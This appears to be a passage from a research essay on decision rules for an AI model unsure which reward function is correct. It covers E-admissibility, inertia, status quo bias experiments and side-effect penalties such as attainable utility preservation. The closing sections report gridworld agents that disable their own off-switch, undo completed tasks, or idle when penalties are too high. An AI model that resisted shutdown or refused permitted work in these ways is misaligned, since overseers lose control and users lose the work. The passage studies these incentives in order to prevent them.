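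Adding option D, which scores 5 whatever the user wants, creates a more serious problem. A is then best over about 0.44 of the range, B over 0.30 and D over 0.26. Breadth of support selects A (deletion), even though D has a better worst case, a smaller largest regret (7 against 12) and a higher expected value at even weights (5 against 4). The measure reflects where an option is best but not by how much, so a good compromise can score badly because more extreme options beat it at both ends of the range.

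Reading 0.54 as the probability that deletion is the better choice requires probabilities for the values of w. These would average out to a single weight, as in Levi's objection to reliability grades. If all values of w were equally likely, for instance, the average would be 0.5 and the assistant should choose D when it is available. Without such probabilities, it is hard to see why a wide range of weights should count for more than a narrow one.

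With two options, two candidates and no restriction on w, minimax regret, breadth and expected value at even weights always agree. The agreement between regret and breadth therefore doesn't provide two independent reasons to choose A from the original pair. A leads B by 14 points if the user wants space and trails by 12 if the user wants records. Minimax regret favours A because it has the larger lead. The extent of A is its lead divided by the sum of both leads, 14/26, which is again 7/13. Expected value at even weights favours A by half the difference between the leads, or 1 point.

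Jansen and colleagues also propose a graded entry test, which helps with the objection that E-admissibility excludes C too abruptly. An option passes if, for each rival, some permissible distribution makes it at least as good as that rival, and if all the distributions used lie within a distance ε of one another. The test is E-admissibility when ε = 0 and maximality when ε is large enough. C is at least as good as A up to w = 0.375 and at least as good as B from w = 0.6, so it passes once ε reaches 0.225. An assistant that set ε at 0.3 would therefore admit C, and either security or regret would then select it. If C were unavailable, inaction (N) would need an ε of 0.55, so the assistant would exclude it. The assistant would still need a reason for choosing 0.3.

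### One weighting, or fewer of them

The simplest way to choose between A and B is to adopt one value of w and compare expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richard Jeffrey was willing to adopt a uniform distribution in such cases. He regarded it as a precise description of his uncertainty, though critics would consider the precision unjustified. In the shared drive example, this means w = 0.5, and deletion has the higher expected value, 4 compared with 3.

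Using expected value as the second criterion, however, makes the first step redundant. Let w₀ be the weight the assistant adopts from its permissible set, and let a be the option with the highest V(a; w₀) on the whole menu. Then a is best under a permissible weighting, so it is E-admissible and the first step can never remove it. An assistant that skipped that step and maximised expected value with a weight of w₀ would make the same choice.

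Breadth of support has the same property, because an option that is never best has no support to measure. The first step does matter for security and regret:

| Second criterion | Choosing from A and B | Choosing from A, B and D | Choosing from N, A, B and C with no first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | B | D | C |
| Regret | A | D | C |
| Breadth of support | A | A | A |
| Expected value at w = 0.5 | A | D | A |

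An agent can also combine one weighting with a concern for the worst case. Jansen and colleagues describe a criterion from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, under which the agent maximises α times the expected value at w₀ plus 1 − α times the worst score. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the agent trusts w₀. At w₀ = 0.5, deletion scores 8α − 4 and archiving scores 5α − 2, so between those two the assistant should archive if α is below 2/3 and delete if it is above. Among all the options, archiving never ranks first, because C scores 2 at every α and leads until α reaches 3/4, after which A leads.

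This criterion is equivalent to Γ-maximin with a smaller set of distributions around w₀. At α = 0.8, for example, the assistant considers only weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Gärdenfors and Sahlin similarly propose discarding unreliable distributions before applying Γ-maximin, with a reliability threshold that depends on the circumstances. Levi's rule instead removes options before comparing worst cases.

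As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their method needs only a ranking of distributions by reliability. The grades therefore do not have to behave like probabilities, which weakens Levi's objection that an agent could average over them. But Gärdenfors and Sahlin say little about what reliability is, and the choice on the shared drive depends heavily on where the assistant sets the threshold:

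| Weights kept | Worst value of A | Worst value of B | Worst value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 | C |

An assistant with no record of the user's preferences has no grounds for choosing between these ranges. Evidence about the user could provide grounds, but it need not favour the middle of the range. Suppose the assistant learns that the user is either desperate for space or legally obliged to keep everything, but not which. The reliable weights are then close to 0 and 1. If D is available, Γ-maximin still selects it, because the worst cases lie at the ends of the range. E-admissibility applied to the same weights excludes D, because D is best only for weights between 0.3 and 0.5625. Combining reliability grades with Levi's first step therefore requires deciding whether to restore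 the discarded averages of the reliable weights.

### Picking without a reason

If none of these criteria seems justified, the assistant might take either A or B. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein credits the distinction between picking and choosing to a 1977 article by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People choose when their preferences determine which alternative they take, and pick when they are strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans, whose life would be much harder if every such case required a reason.

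Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from formal lotteries, such as coin tosses, and from acting on a hunch or a brute desire. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, but that each is equally desirable in the right circumstances.

The soup-can example justifies less in the shared-drive case than it seems to. The shopper can take any can because it makes no difference which one, but A and B are incomparable, not tied, and the assistant has strong reasons on both sides. Under E-admissibility the assistant may have no alternative to picking, but this justification differs from indifference and gives the assistant more reason to look for further information first.

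Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends handing the decision to a random device, arguing that this has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. Such a benefit gives a person a reason to toss a coin, but it is less clear that it gives software a reason to do the same when tidying a drive.

### The argument against tossing a coin

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, argue that an agent that accepts E-admissibility often should not randomise among the options it leaves open. They reach this conclusion by applying decision theories to the question of how to make choices. In an earlier draft, Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argued that a theory cannot be correct if it then rules out following its own verdicts, since following the correct account of rationality can't be irrational. E-admissibility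 does not fail in this way, because it permits some strategies that comply with it. Randomising is usually not one of them. The argument has five steps:

1. A picking strategy specifies what the agent will do on every menu it might face, either by naming an option or by giving each option a probability. The agent is unsure which menu it will face, so the strategy's value is an average over the possible menus.
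2. Under any single distribution over the facts, a strategy is best only if it is practically certain to select an option that is best under that distribution, whichever menu comes up.
3. The agent applies E-admissibility to strategies as well as to options. A strategy passes only if one permissible distribution supports everything it selects.
4. A strategy that randomises among all the E-admissible options gives each of them some chance. Suppose that, for every permissible distribution, there is some chance of a menu on which one of those options is not the best. The strategy then falls short of the best under every permissible distribution.
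5. The strategy is therefore not E-admissible, although every option it might select is.

The argument also applies to an agent that doesn't toss a coin but has definite probabilities for what it will end up picking.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to work on the original drive or on a second drive that belongs to the same user. On the second drive, deletion scores 8 if the user wants space and −6 if the user wants records, and the other options score as before. On each drive, A and B are the only E-admissible options. Deletion is the better of the two when w is above 6/13 on the original drive and above 7/12 on the second.

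If the assistant tosses a fair coin on whichever drive it gets, it averages 4 points if the user wants space and 1.5 if the user wants records. If it deletes on the original drive and archives on the other, it averages 5 and 2, so this plan beats the coin whatever the user wants. The plan is also E-admissible, because it is best for any w between 6/13 and 7/12.

The argument does not work if the assistant knows it will be working on the original drive. At w = 6/13, deletion, archiving and any lottery between them are equally good, so the coin toss is E-admissible. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which depends on the set of distributions being convex. If only the two original candidates counted, the coin toss would not be E-admissible, because it scores 5 where deletion scores 12, and 2 where archiving scores 8.

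The result for maximality needs stronger assumptions. The agent must have a definite probability distribution over the menus it might face, and ties for the highest expected value must have probability zero under every weighting. Without those assumptions, maximality can permit strategies that no single distribution supports.

The argument counts against any second criterion whose selections do not fit a single distribution, not only chance, and so it applies to Levi's own rule. Pettigrew and colleagues use a version of the Ellsberg urn with two pairs of bets. In the first pair, one bet pays 10 on red, and its rival pays 11 on black and 1 otherwise. In the second, one bet pays 10 on black or yellow, and its rival pays 1 on black and 11 otherwise. Γ-maximin selects the bet on red from the first pair and the bet on black or yellow from the second. Levi's rule does the same, since both bets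 in each pair are E-admissible. If the agent is equally likely to face either pair, these selections average 5 whatever colour comes up, while the opposite selections average 6. Regret avoids the problem as long as every menu has two options and the same two candidates, because it then always agrees with w = 0.5.

Someone who favors the coin could reply that the assistant will work on only one of the drives, so what it would have done on the other is irrelevant. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that someone might doubt the value of this kind of coordination. The doubt seems reasonable for a single decision, but it is weaker for an assistant that works on thousands of drives, half of each kind. Users who want space would then average 5 points under the coordinated plan, compared with 4 under the coin, and users who want records would average 2, compared with 1.5.

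Pettigrew and colleagues also consider an agent whose probabilities for what it will pick are themselves imprecise. Maximality allows this, but one natural extension of E-admissibility still requires the agent to settle on a single distribution. They leave open how much the resulting view differs from a permissive form of expected utility theory, in which the evidence allows several precise probabilities and the agent adopts one.

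Their remedy is for the agent to select one distribution from its set and use it for every menu. But the assistant cannot leave that selection to chance either. Suppose it tosses a coin once, in advance, to choose between a high weight that favours deletion on both drives and a low one that favours archiving on both. Its average is 4 points if the user wants space and 1.5 if the user wants records, the same as if it had tossed the coin on the drive. It therefore has to choose a weight without randomising, although it used a set of weights because it had no grounds for preferring one. If it finds a reason to choose w = 0.5, it can meet the requirement, but it then decides between A and B by expected value and no longer needs E-admissibility.

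## Keeping the status quo unless every candidate favours a change

An assistant that can't decide between deletion (A) and archiving (B) still has a current course of action, such as leaving the drive alone. An inertia rule makes that course the fallback, which the agent leaves only for an option that scores better under every candidate. The rule doesn't require weights or a random choice. It also doesn't require a common unit, because it only compares two scores under the same candidate.

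*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which first circulated in 1986, gives the standard account of this rule. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

### Unanimity and inertia

Bewley takes a standard set of axioms for expected utility and drops completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. The remaining axioms imply that there is a set Π of probability distributions such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when

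E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

For the shared drive, this means the assistant prefers a to b when a scores higher than b under every candidate i (rᵢ(a) > rᵢ(b)). Bewley credits the mathematics to earlier writers, including Robert Aumann and Peter Walley, and claims only the emphasis on inertia as new.

Unanimity leaves A, B and C unranked, so Bewley adds two assumptions about behaviour. Under maximality, the agent follows a plan that no other plan beats under every distribution. Under inertia, when new options appear, the agent switches only to a plan that beats its current one under every distribution.

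Inertia doesn't follow from the rest of the theory. An agent that chose a plan for its whole life at the outset could reasonably choose one that was incomparable with its initial position, so its preferences don't require it to stay put. Bewley accepts this and calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality". He counts an agent as rational if it does the best it can for its own interests and values. If those don't rank two options, neither choice is a mistake, and a habit of staying put is as rational as any other.

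Bewley also concedes that preferences alone do not predict decisions. Two people with identical preferences can settle on different unbeaten options, and neither will want to switch to the other's. He grants that this may be a defect in a theory, but he suspects that preferences really do leave some decisions undetermined.

Bewley wanted partly to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If each has a single probability for an event and the two numbers differ, some bet looks good to both. But if one person puts the chance between 0.3 and 0.6 and the other puts it between 0.5 and 0.8, they won't bet. The second will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, but only for less than 0.5, and the first will sell one only for more than 0.6. They would bet only if one person's lowest probability exceeded the other's highest. Bewley thinks similar reasoning may explain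 why many kinds of insurance have no market and why wages change so slowly.

He offers three versions of inertia, which differ in how the new options arrive:

- They come as a complete surprise, so the agent had given them probability zero.
- The agent foresaw them, but they are independent of its other choices. Bewley proves that some unbeaten plan then has the inertia property.
- The agent cannot plan for everything, and it abandons its rough plans only for an improvement.

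Bewley says the third version is probably the one to use in applications, but he gives an example that exposes a weakness in it. Someone must decide how much to borrow against next year's income, which will be either 3 or 5. The probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3, and there is a small chance of later being offered insurance against it. If the person ignores that chance, one reasonable plan is to borrow 2. When the insurance is offered, buying it doesn't help under every distribution, so the person refuses out of inertia. But a plan to borrow slightly more, and to buy a little insurance if it became available, would have been better under every distribution, however small the chance of an offer. Bewley concludes that ignoring the chance was not rational. He still defends inertia on the grounds that nobody can foresee every contingency and that changing plans less often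 makes life simpler.

### Where the agent starts

The rule's choice on the shared drive depends on where the assistant starts as well as on the menu.

| Starting point | Menu N, A, B, C | Without C | With D added to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | C | N | D |
| A: delete old files | A | A | A |
| B: copy all to an archive | B | B | B |
| C: compress logs | C | – | D |

An assistant that starts at N moves to C, the only original option that beats N under both candidates. If C is unavailable, it does nothing. An assistant that starts at A or B stays there on every menu. It doesn't switch from A even to D, which guarantees 5 points, because the switch would lose 7 points if the user wants space.

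In Bewley's surprise version, the status quo is the agent's planned behaviour, which may differ from the present state of the world. An assistant that has scheduled a deletion for tonight therefore has A as its status quo, although every file is still there. A second assistant with the same user and information, but nothing scheduled, has N as its status quo. The first assistant deletes the files, and the second compresses the logs.

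The rule also sets no limit on how much the agent gives up by staying. Suppose the assistant at A finds an option that scores 11 if the user wants space and 50 if the user wants records. It rejects the option because switching would lose 1 point under the first candidate, even though it would gain 54 under the second.

Staying at N is harder to justify than the table suggests, because Bewley allows an agent to choose lotteries over plans. The earlier lottery, which deletes with probability 0.4 and archives with probability 0.6, beats both N and C under both candidates. Any lottery that deletes with a probability between 1/7 and 2/3 and otherwise archives also beats N, so an agent that may randomise has to leave N even when C is missing. Splitting the drive would have the same effect if deleting 40% of the folders and archiving the rest earned 40% of A's score plus 60% of B's. However, no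 lottery gives an assistant that starts at A a reason to switch, because A scores 12 if the user wants space and every other option scores less.

Evidence about the user can also lead the assistant to act. Suppose the assistant learns that w, the probability that the user wants space, lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and it switches options only if every weight in that range favours the change. Deletion is then worth between 0.8 and 7.2, and archiving between 1 and 5, so both beat N at every weight. C does too. None of the three beats another at every weight, so the inertia rule permits a move to any of them, and the assistant will then keep whichever it takes.

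### Choosing among the improvements

Later theories supply a way to choose among several options that all beat the status quo. In 2005, the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok did so by starting from choices instead of preferences. They consider an agent that faces menus both with and without a status quo. Alongside standard consistency conditions for choices that share a status quo, they impose three axioms that link different situations:

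- *Status quo bias:* if the agent would choose y when something else is its status quo, it chooses y and nothing else when y is the status quo.
- *Dominance:* suppose y is the agent's only choice from a smaller menu when x is the status quo, and the agent would choose y from the whole menu if it had no status quo. Then it also chooses y from the whole menu when x is the status quo.
- *Status quo irrelevance:* a status quo that the agent would abandon on every smaller menu has no effect on its choice.

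An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it scored options on several criteria. It leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If several options qualify, it picks the one with the highest overall score, which combines the criteria. It uses the same score to choose when there is no status quo. An observer infers the criteria from the agent's choices, whereas the assistant starts with its candidate reward functions.

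Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, applies this approach to uncertain outcomes. Whereas Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and inertia, Ortoleva assumes a bias towards the status quo and derives Bewley's test, under which the agent moves only if moving is better under every distribution in a set. With further axioms, the agent chooses among the improvements by using either a single distribution from inside the set or Γ-maximin over a smaller set within it.

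These methods can give different results. When w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, an assistant that chooses among the improvements at w = 0.5 deletes the files. If it compares worst cases for w between 0.35 and 0.65, it compresses the logs. The assistant can use unanimity to decide whether to leave N, but it still needs one of the second criteria from earlier sections to choose among the improvements.

Ortoleva also finds that having a status quo makes an agent more cautious. An investor who is neutral towards both risk and unknown probabilities when there is no status quo will demand a premium to give up a safe asset they already hold.

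People who face a hard choice sometimes put it off, which Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, separates from keeping a status quo. Someone who can't decide between two insurance policies and so stays uninsured has postponed the choice. Someone who already holds one of the policies, compares it with the other and keeps it may be showing status quo bias. (Gerasimou's word for postponing is "deferral", but here the agent doesn't hand the choice to anyone else.)

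In this model, the agent chooses an option if nothing on the menu beats it and it beats at least one other option. If no option qualifies, the agent chooses nothing. In a variant where it has to choose, it may then take any option. On the full menu, the assistant compresses the logs, because C beats N while A and B beat nothing. Without C, no option beats any other, so the assistant postpones. Gerasimou does not treat postponing as a scored option, because an agent that postpones has not judged postponing better than the alternatives. When there is a status quo, the model uses Bewley's rule.

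Gerasimou's rule explains the attraction effect. When A and B are the only options, the assistant postpones. If someone adds a clumsier way to delete the files, scoring 11 and −5, A beats that option, so the assistant deletes the files. Experiments find that people respond to such decoys in much the same way. The rule is risky for an assistant because anyone could steer its choice by adding a useless option.

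### Falling back on a sure outcome

A 2010 theorem by Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler connects unanimity with the worst-case test. In it, the agent has two rankings. The first contains the comparisons the agent could convince others of, and may be incomplete. The second guides its choices and must rank every option. Two conditions link the rankings. If the first ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the second. If the first does not rank an uncertain option at least as high as a sure outcome, the agent chooses the sure outcome. Given these conditions and standard axioms on each ranking, the first ranks options by unanimity across a set of probability distributions, and the second ranks them by their worst expected value across the same set.

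The shared drive example shows why. A sure outcome is one that scores the same under every candidate. If the status quo is a sure −5, deletion is better whatever the user wants, so the assistant deletes. If the status quo is a sure −3, deletion is worse if the user wants records, so not every candidate favours deletion and the assistant keeps the status quo. The assistant's choice switches at −4, so it treats deletion as worth exactly its security level. By the same reasoning, it treats archiving as worth −2, and so ranks archiving above deletion even though the candidates disagree about which is better. Repeating this for every option produces Γ-maximin on the whole menu.

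N is a sure outcome, since it scores 0 under both candidates. An inertia rule that starts at N leaves it only if some option scores above 0 under every candidate, and Γ-maximin leaves N in exactly the same cases. The two rules can still differ on which option replaces N. For w between 0.3 and 0.7, inertia permits A, B or C, while Γ-maximin picks C because its worst value is the highest.

Bewley's rule resembles Γ-maximin only when the status quo is certain. An assistant that starts at the uncertain option A keeps A under Bewley's rule, but Γ-maximin moves it to C, or to N if C is unavailable. Bewley draws a similar contrast for insurance. Someone who holds a risky asset and maximises the worst case will be keen to insure it. A person with inertia may not buy the insurance, because buying it doesn't look better under every distribution.

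Under the theorem, an agent can therefore defend doing nothing, N, on the grounds that N is certain, whether or not N is the status quo. This defence has the same drawback as Γ-maximin, because it permits N even though N is not E-admissible when A and B are both available.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people have gaps in their preferences and whether they keep the status quo when they meet one, as Bewley's theory says. Gaps are hard to detect because a person who has to choose will choose something.

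In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave each of 55 participants 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a €15 prize for drawing the right colour. One urn had a known mix, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. The other had an unknown mix that stayed the same. Participants could also let a fair random device choose the urn. Someone who has a single probability for the unknown urn, or who follows Γ-maximin, should use the device at most once, at the point where the urns are equally good. Of the 35 participants left after Cettolin and Riedl excluded those who made plainly inferior choices, 48% used the device at least twice. In a control experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of participants used the device at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated use in the main experiment.

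Some people may simply like to randomise. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version, adds an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. About half of the participants again made choices that standard models with complete preferences could not explain. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. About a quarter of all participants were therefore clear cases of incomplete preferences.

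In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people report gaps in their preferences directly. The 639 online participants in the main sample compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their answers, ignoring any comparison marked "I don't know", and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. About 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but only in about 3% of comparisons. In a treatment with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of participants gave that answer at least once.

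The share was the same when participants knew the probabilities, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the gaps to imprecise tastes. That makes their participants more like the assistant, which is unsure how to score its options, than like Bewley's agents, who are unsure of the probabilities. When participants had to choose, 95% reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they were free not to answer. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as hidden incompleteness, but accept that error could explain some of it.

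Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this payment scheme does not guarantee an incentive to answer truthfully. In each of 12 rounds, their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, participants stated what known chance of winning would be equally good, as either a number or a range. They could also mix the two bets. Even very flexible models of complete preferences, which allow for a liking for hedging, rule out some combinations of answers. About 73% of participants gave such a combination at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds.

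Bewley's theory fits many of the ranges well. If someone thinks the left shape has a 40% to 70% chance of being larger, the right shape should have a 30% to 60% chance, and the four numbers average 50%. In about half the rounds where participants gave a range, the average was within one percentage point of 50%. These results support unanimity, but they don't test inertia because the experiment had no status quo. Halevy and colleagues instead assumed that participants would randomise when they couldn't rank the bets.

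The evidence on inertia is thinner and more mixed. Ortoleva reports a 2006 experiment by Roca and colleagues, who gave participants a bet and then offered to exchange it for another. Participants tended to keep a bet with unknown odds even when the alternative had known odds. The worst-case reading of Ellsberg's urn predicts the opposite. Inertia easily explains the result, but so does loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* distinguishes the two by noting that loss aversion predicts a bias towards the status quo in every case, while incomplete preferences predict it only when the odds are unclear.

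Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, found that participants chose the status quo more often when there were more alternatives. Bewley's inertia rule cannot produce this pattern, because a longer menu can only add options that every candidate might prefer to the status quo. Dean attributes the effect to people avoiding a difficult decision, and finds that theories based on preferences work better when the menu is short. Some apparent inertia in people therefore has nothing to do with unanimity, and an agent that can compare a long list of options has no reason to copy it.

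### Whether being current is a reason

The main objection to the inertia rule is that being already in place doesn't make an option better. The status quo may have come about by accident, or been chosen by someone with different aims. If a previous administrator scheduled the deletion without much thought, the assistant's rule protects that decision as firmly as it would a carefully considered one.

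Change takes time, and people who rely on the current arrangement have to adjust. The scores can include these drawbacks, so accounting for them doesn't require an inertia rule. If any departure from N loses 1 point, compressing the logs is still worth 1 and the assistant should do it. If a departure loses 3 points, C falls to −1 and the assistant should leave the drive alone. The drawbacks of switching also can't explain the extreme refusals. An assistant at A that turns down the option scoring 11 and 50 could justify its refusal at every weight only if switching lost at least 54 points.

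Another reply, developed by Gilboa and Fan Wang, is that the default carries information. If the old files have sat on the drive for years, perhaps the user wants them there. Suppose that a user who wants records would leave the files in place 90% of the time, and a user who wants space 30% of the time. Finding the files still there then cuts the odds that the user wants space by two thirds. If the assistant started with w between 0.3 and 0.7, its range is now roughly 0.13 to 0.44. Deletion no longer beats N across the whole range, so the information does count against the most drastic change.

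But it supports archiving rather than doing nothing, because archiving is now worth at least 3.6 and beats N, A and C at every remaining weight. The assistant has already used the status quo to adjust the weights, so using it again as a reason to stay would count the same information twice. The reply is also weaker if the user has never opened the folder, because the files would then be there whatever the user wanted. And an assistant that permits every weight from 0 to 1 before the update learns nothing, because the update leaves that range unchanged.

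Bewley relies most on the reply that inertia protects an agent from exploitation. An agent that chooses haphazardly between incomparable options might accept a series of exchanges that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus a fee. An agent with inertia accepts only exchanges that improve its score under every candidate, so it can never return to its starting point with less. The current option therefore matters as a record of what the agent has already secured. However, this argument supports having some consistent rule, not inertia in particular. An assistant that always maximised expected value at w = 0.5 would have the same protection, and its choice would not depend on who had scheduled the deletion.

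## Doing nothing as the default, and when it becomes the usual outcome

An inertia rule can protect whatever is already under way, including a deletion somebody scheduled by accident. Designers of artificial agents often choose a narrower default, the no-op. Its score of 0 is easy to accept when an assistant has just opened the drive, but stopping in the middle of a job may change a great deal.

### Three versions of doing nothing

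Research on side effects has had to define inaction precisely. A side effect is a change that the agent's reward function fails to mention, such as a vase the agent breaks on its way across a room. Many proposed remedies subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and some baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

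- *Starting state:* the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- *Stepwise inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Suppose the assistant has scheduled the old files for deletion tonight, and the user has since thrown out a folder of photographs. Under the starting-state baseline, both the files and the photographs exist. Under the inaction baseline, the files exist but the photographs are gone. Under the stepwise baseline, the photographs are gone and the files will be deleted tonight, because that is what happens if the assistant does nothing now.

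Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, while the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal elsewhere. With the starting-state baseline and a penalty for losing access to possible future states, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change. The assistant would restore the user's photographs for the same reason.

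In another gridworld, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, several versions of the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, a behaviour known as offsetting. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. The stepwise baseline removed offsetting because it counts each action only once.

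Sometimes, though, the designer wants offsetting. In a later post, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna describes a car that accelerates along a road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car is moving, it will run the light if the agent does nothing. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to brake. The assistant with a scheduled deletion is in a similar position, since the default is now to let the deletion go ahead.

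One proposed solution uses inaction from the start as the baseline and rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done, which discourages it from putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, many tasks have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist being switched off.

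All three baselines assume that the default is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out a further problem with the stepwise baseline. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it.

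The assistant can make the same mistake when moving the drive's files to a new server. Suppose it is halfway through the move. Finishing scores 3 if the user wants space and −1 if the user wants records. If the assistant scores stopping at 0, Γ-maximin selects stopping, and so does an inertia rule that treats stopping as the status quo. But if stopping would leave half the folders impossible to open on either server, so that its correct score is −6 whichever the user wants, both rules select finishing.

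A designer can replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, though this takes work for each new task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also describes a proposal by Kosoy to measure an agent against one that always delegates to a human. In the calculations below, N is harmless and scores 0.

### A penalty for departing from the no-op

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built the stepwise no-op into a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a main reward function R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn in future under that function if it takes action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

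penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where the scale is the sum of the auxiliary values under the no-op and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary functions need not include the correct reward function, because an action that makes many goals harder to achieve, such as breaking equipment, probably makes the correct one harder too. In the gridworld experiments, five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough.

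Each of the five gridworlds had one side effect for the agent to avoid. Keeping the rest of AUP fixed and changing only the baseline gave these results:

| What the agent should do | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without wedging a crate in a corner | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
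| Leave its own off-switch working | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Let a pallet reach the person waiting for it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An agent with no penalty wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. The successful stepwise agent used an accurate model of its world to look several steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch, because a one-step comparison undercounted the effect of preventing a shutdown that was still a step away.

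An AUP agent does nothing when λ is too high. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary function. The penalty therefore equals the scale, so the deduction is λ and a goal worth 1 is worth only 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal, even when it has a harmless route.

AUP also penalises improvements. In the shared drive example, let the main reward be expected value at w = 0.5 and the auxiliary functions be the two candidates. The agent makes one final choice among the four options, so each option's auxiliary values are its scores. Because N scores 0, the scale would also be 0, so the calculation uses the average change instead, as a later version of AUP does. The average change is 8 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C.

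The options are then worth 4 − 8λ, 3 − 5λ and 2 − 2λ, against 0 for N. The assistant deletes the files if λ is below 1/3, compresses the logs if λ is between 1/3 and 1, and does nothing if λ is above 1. When it does nothing, it rejects an option that beats N under both candidates and that an inertia rule starting at N would accept.

Counting only losses would avoid this. The average loss is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the assistant would delete the files if λ is below 1 and compress the logs if λ is above 1. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a loss-only penalty. But Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, and the loss-only version of AUP failed the off-switch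 test.

A follow-up suggests that a cautious agent need not give up much reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which small disturbances can spread unpredictably. In a test that varied the settings, the default version earned 98% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. On a harder task, it earned 111% as much reward and caused 39% of the side effects. Raising λ to five times its default made the agent more conservative, and raising it further made the agent stop moving entirely.

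Lindner and colleagues expect this "inaction incentive" to be worst where small actions have large consequences. If moving at all changes the weather a month later, every action looks like a large departure from the no-op. A low λ lets the agent act but also allows real damage. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because the agent will notice more of these differences. The SafeLife results show that the problem is not inevitable in a chaotic environment, but the agent there used one learned auxiliary function, not a detailed comparison of states.

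### When each rule idles

The rules from earlier sections have no λ to set, so whether they idle depends on the menu and the candidates. An inertia rule that starts at N leaves it in the same cases as Γ-maximin. Ties aside, both rules idle when every other option has a negative worst score:

for every option b other than N, there is a candidate i with rᵢ(b) < 0.

The objections can come from different candidates. On the menu N, A, B, no candidate ranks N first, yet both rules select it.

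Levi's rule idles when N is E-admissible, which means that a single weighting must count against everything at once:

there is a weighting w such that V(b; w) ≤ 0 for every option b.

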